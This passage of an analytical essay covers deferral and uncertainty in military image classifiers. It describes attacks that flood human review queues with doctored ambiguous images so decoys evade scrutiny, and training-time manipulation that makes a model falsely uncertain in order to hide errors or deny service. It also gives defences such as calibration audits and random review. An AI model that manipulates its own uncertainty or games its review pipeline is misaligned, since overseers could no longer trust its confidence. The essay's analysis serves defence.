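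In an approach called learning to defer, a system learns when to pass a case on, and to whom, instead of using a fixed threshold. This decision is a program's output, so an attacker can manipulate it in the same way as a label. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) introduces two attacks that significantly degrade existing designs and proposes a more robust method.

#### Filling the review queue

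Suppose a system processes 1,000 pictures an hour and passes 40 to an analyst, who has time to look at 50. Of those 40, 20 show decoys. The enemy then doctors 200 pictures of real vehicles just enough to make the system doubtful, and the queue grows to 240. If the analyst picks 50 at random, she will see about four of the 20 decoys, even though the system hasn't mislabeled any pictures.

The flood would probably make her worse at judging the pictures she does reach. Decoys have gone from half of her queue to about 8%, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In Calhoun and colleagues' convoy experiment, extra mental work also made students think less about alternative explanations. These findings come from other tasks, so they suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. In Biros and colleagues' experiment, an excess of false alarms followed combined warnings and training.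 An attack could also produce that excess without anyone issuing a warning.

Her commander could shorten the queue by lowering the threshold from 90% to 70%, but then any decoy that the system labels "launcher" with 80% confidence would go through without review. An enemy could therefore get such decoys past the analyst by first flooding her with ambiguous pictures of real vehicles.

Limiting how many cases the system may pass on has a similar drawback. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit. This protects reviewers from overload, but doctored pictures can use up the allowance, forcing the system to answer other cases it should have passed on. A better defence might be to send part of the queue to reviewers at random, regardless of the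 system's confidence, and to treat a sudden rise in doubtful pictures as a possible attack. Such a rise could also come from fog or a new camera, so someone would still have to find the cause.

#### Artificial uncertainty

Someone who controls a model's training can make it appear uncertain about chosen cases without altering any pictures. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, shows that people can manipulate uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high. Rabanser's Mirage method creates artificial uncertainty by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

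For example, a lender that wants to turn away a group of good applicants without openly rejecting them could have its model report low confidence for that group and send every case to a slow manual review. In a targeting system, a saboteur could make a classifier doubtful about one type of launcher. The classifier would still label that launcher correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the sabotage, but operators would wait for a second opinion each time one appeared.

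Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with a way of verifying the model's computations. The audit can work because artificial doubt leaves a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's confidence is 60% on a type of launcher that it identifies correctly 95% of the time, it is underconfident by 35 percentage points. If the doubt came from blurred pictures, the model would also make more mistakes.

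An average over all pictures could hide that gap. If 20 of 1,000 test pictures show the affected launcher and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the average error is only 0.7 percentage points, which most engineers would consider excellent. The auditor has to check that type of launcher separately, which requires enough pictures of it. Retuning the temperature wouldn't help much, because one setting applies to every picture.

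### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting helps only if it brings new evidence in time to use it. An analyst who suspects that a parked vehicle is a decoy can wait for the next satellite pass and see whether the vehicle has moved. At night, a radar crew tracking a drone that carries a Luneburg lens may know no more after three minutes than at the start, and by then the drone is closer.

The cost of delay can be added to c:

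c = cost of the check + chance that it finishes too late × damage if it does

If the check itself adds a loss of 0.05 and has a 30% chance of finishing too late, which would lead to damage of 1, c is 0.35. The threshold falls from 95% to 65%, so an operator who is 70% sure should act now, although she should wait if the target were stationary. The enemy can raise c by attacking faster. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 30 km in ten minutes, and one flying at 450 km/h covers it in four. A three-minute check leaves seven minutes to shoot down the slower drone but only one minute for the faster one.

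Jet-powered drones have put Ukraine's defenders under that kind of pressure. In mid-November 2026, Ukraine's prime minister said that Russia could launch 6,500 of them that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). The actual number seems to have been much lower. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 drones of all kinds in November, about 44% of them jet-powered. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's interception rate at around 60% for jet-powered drones, compared with 90% to 95% for those with piston engines. Speed is a likely reason for the difference, but these figures don't show how much of it comes from defenders having less time to identify the drone.

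When there is no time to check, the operator has to weigh one error against the other. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $2 million of damage and an interceptor always hits. Firing is worthwhile if

chance that the drone is armed × $2 million > price of the interceptor

Maurin puts the price of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $1 million interceptor is worth firing only if the drone is more likely than not to be armed. With 40% decoys, an unidentified drone has a 60% chance of being armed, so the crew should fire. With 54% decoys, as on that night in December 2025, the chance is 46%, and firing at every drone would cost more than the damage it prevented. By adding decoys, an attacker can make interceptors not worth firing even though the crew knows exactly how common the decoys are.

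Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, according to Maurin. At that price, firing is worthwhile if the chance that the target is armed exceeds about 1 in 800, so the crew hardly needs to tell decoys from armed drones. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000, about the same as the Sting. The crew could still run out of interceptors, and an interceptor that misses half the time doubles the cost of each success. But a cheaper response makes mistakes less expensive, and this may be easier to achieve than teaching people or programs to doubt the right targets.

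That approach works only when the target has nobody on board. The captain of the *Vincennes* also believed that waiting was dangerous, and it would have been if the aircraft had been an attacking F-14. But the aircraft was an airliner, and the mistaken shot killed everyone on board. A threshold that makes sense for drones would have been indefensible in his situation, even with the same evidence and the same time to decide.
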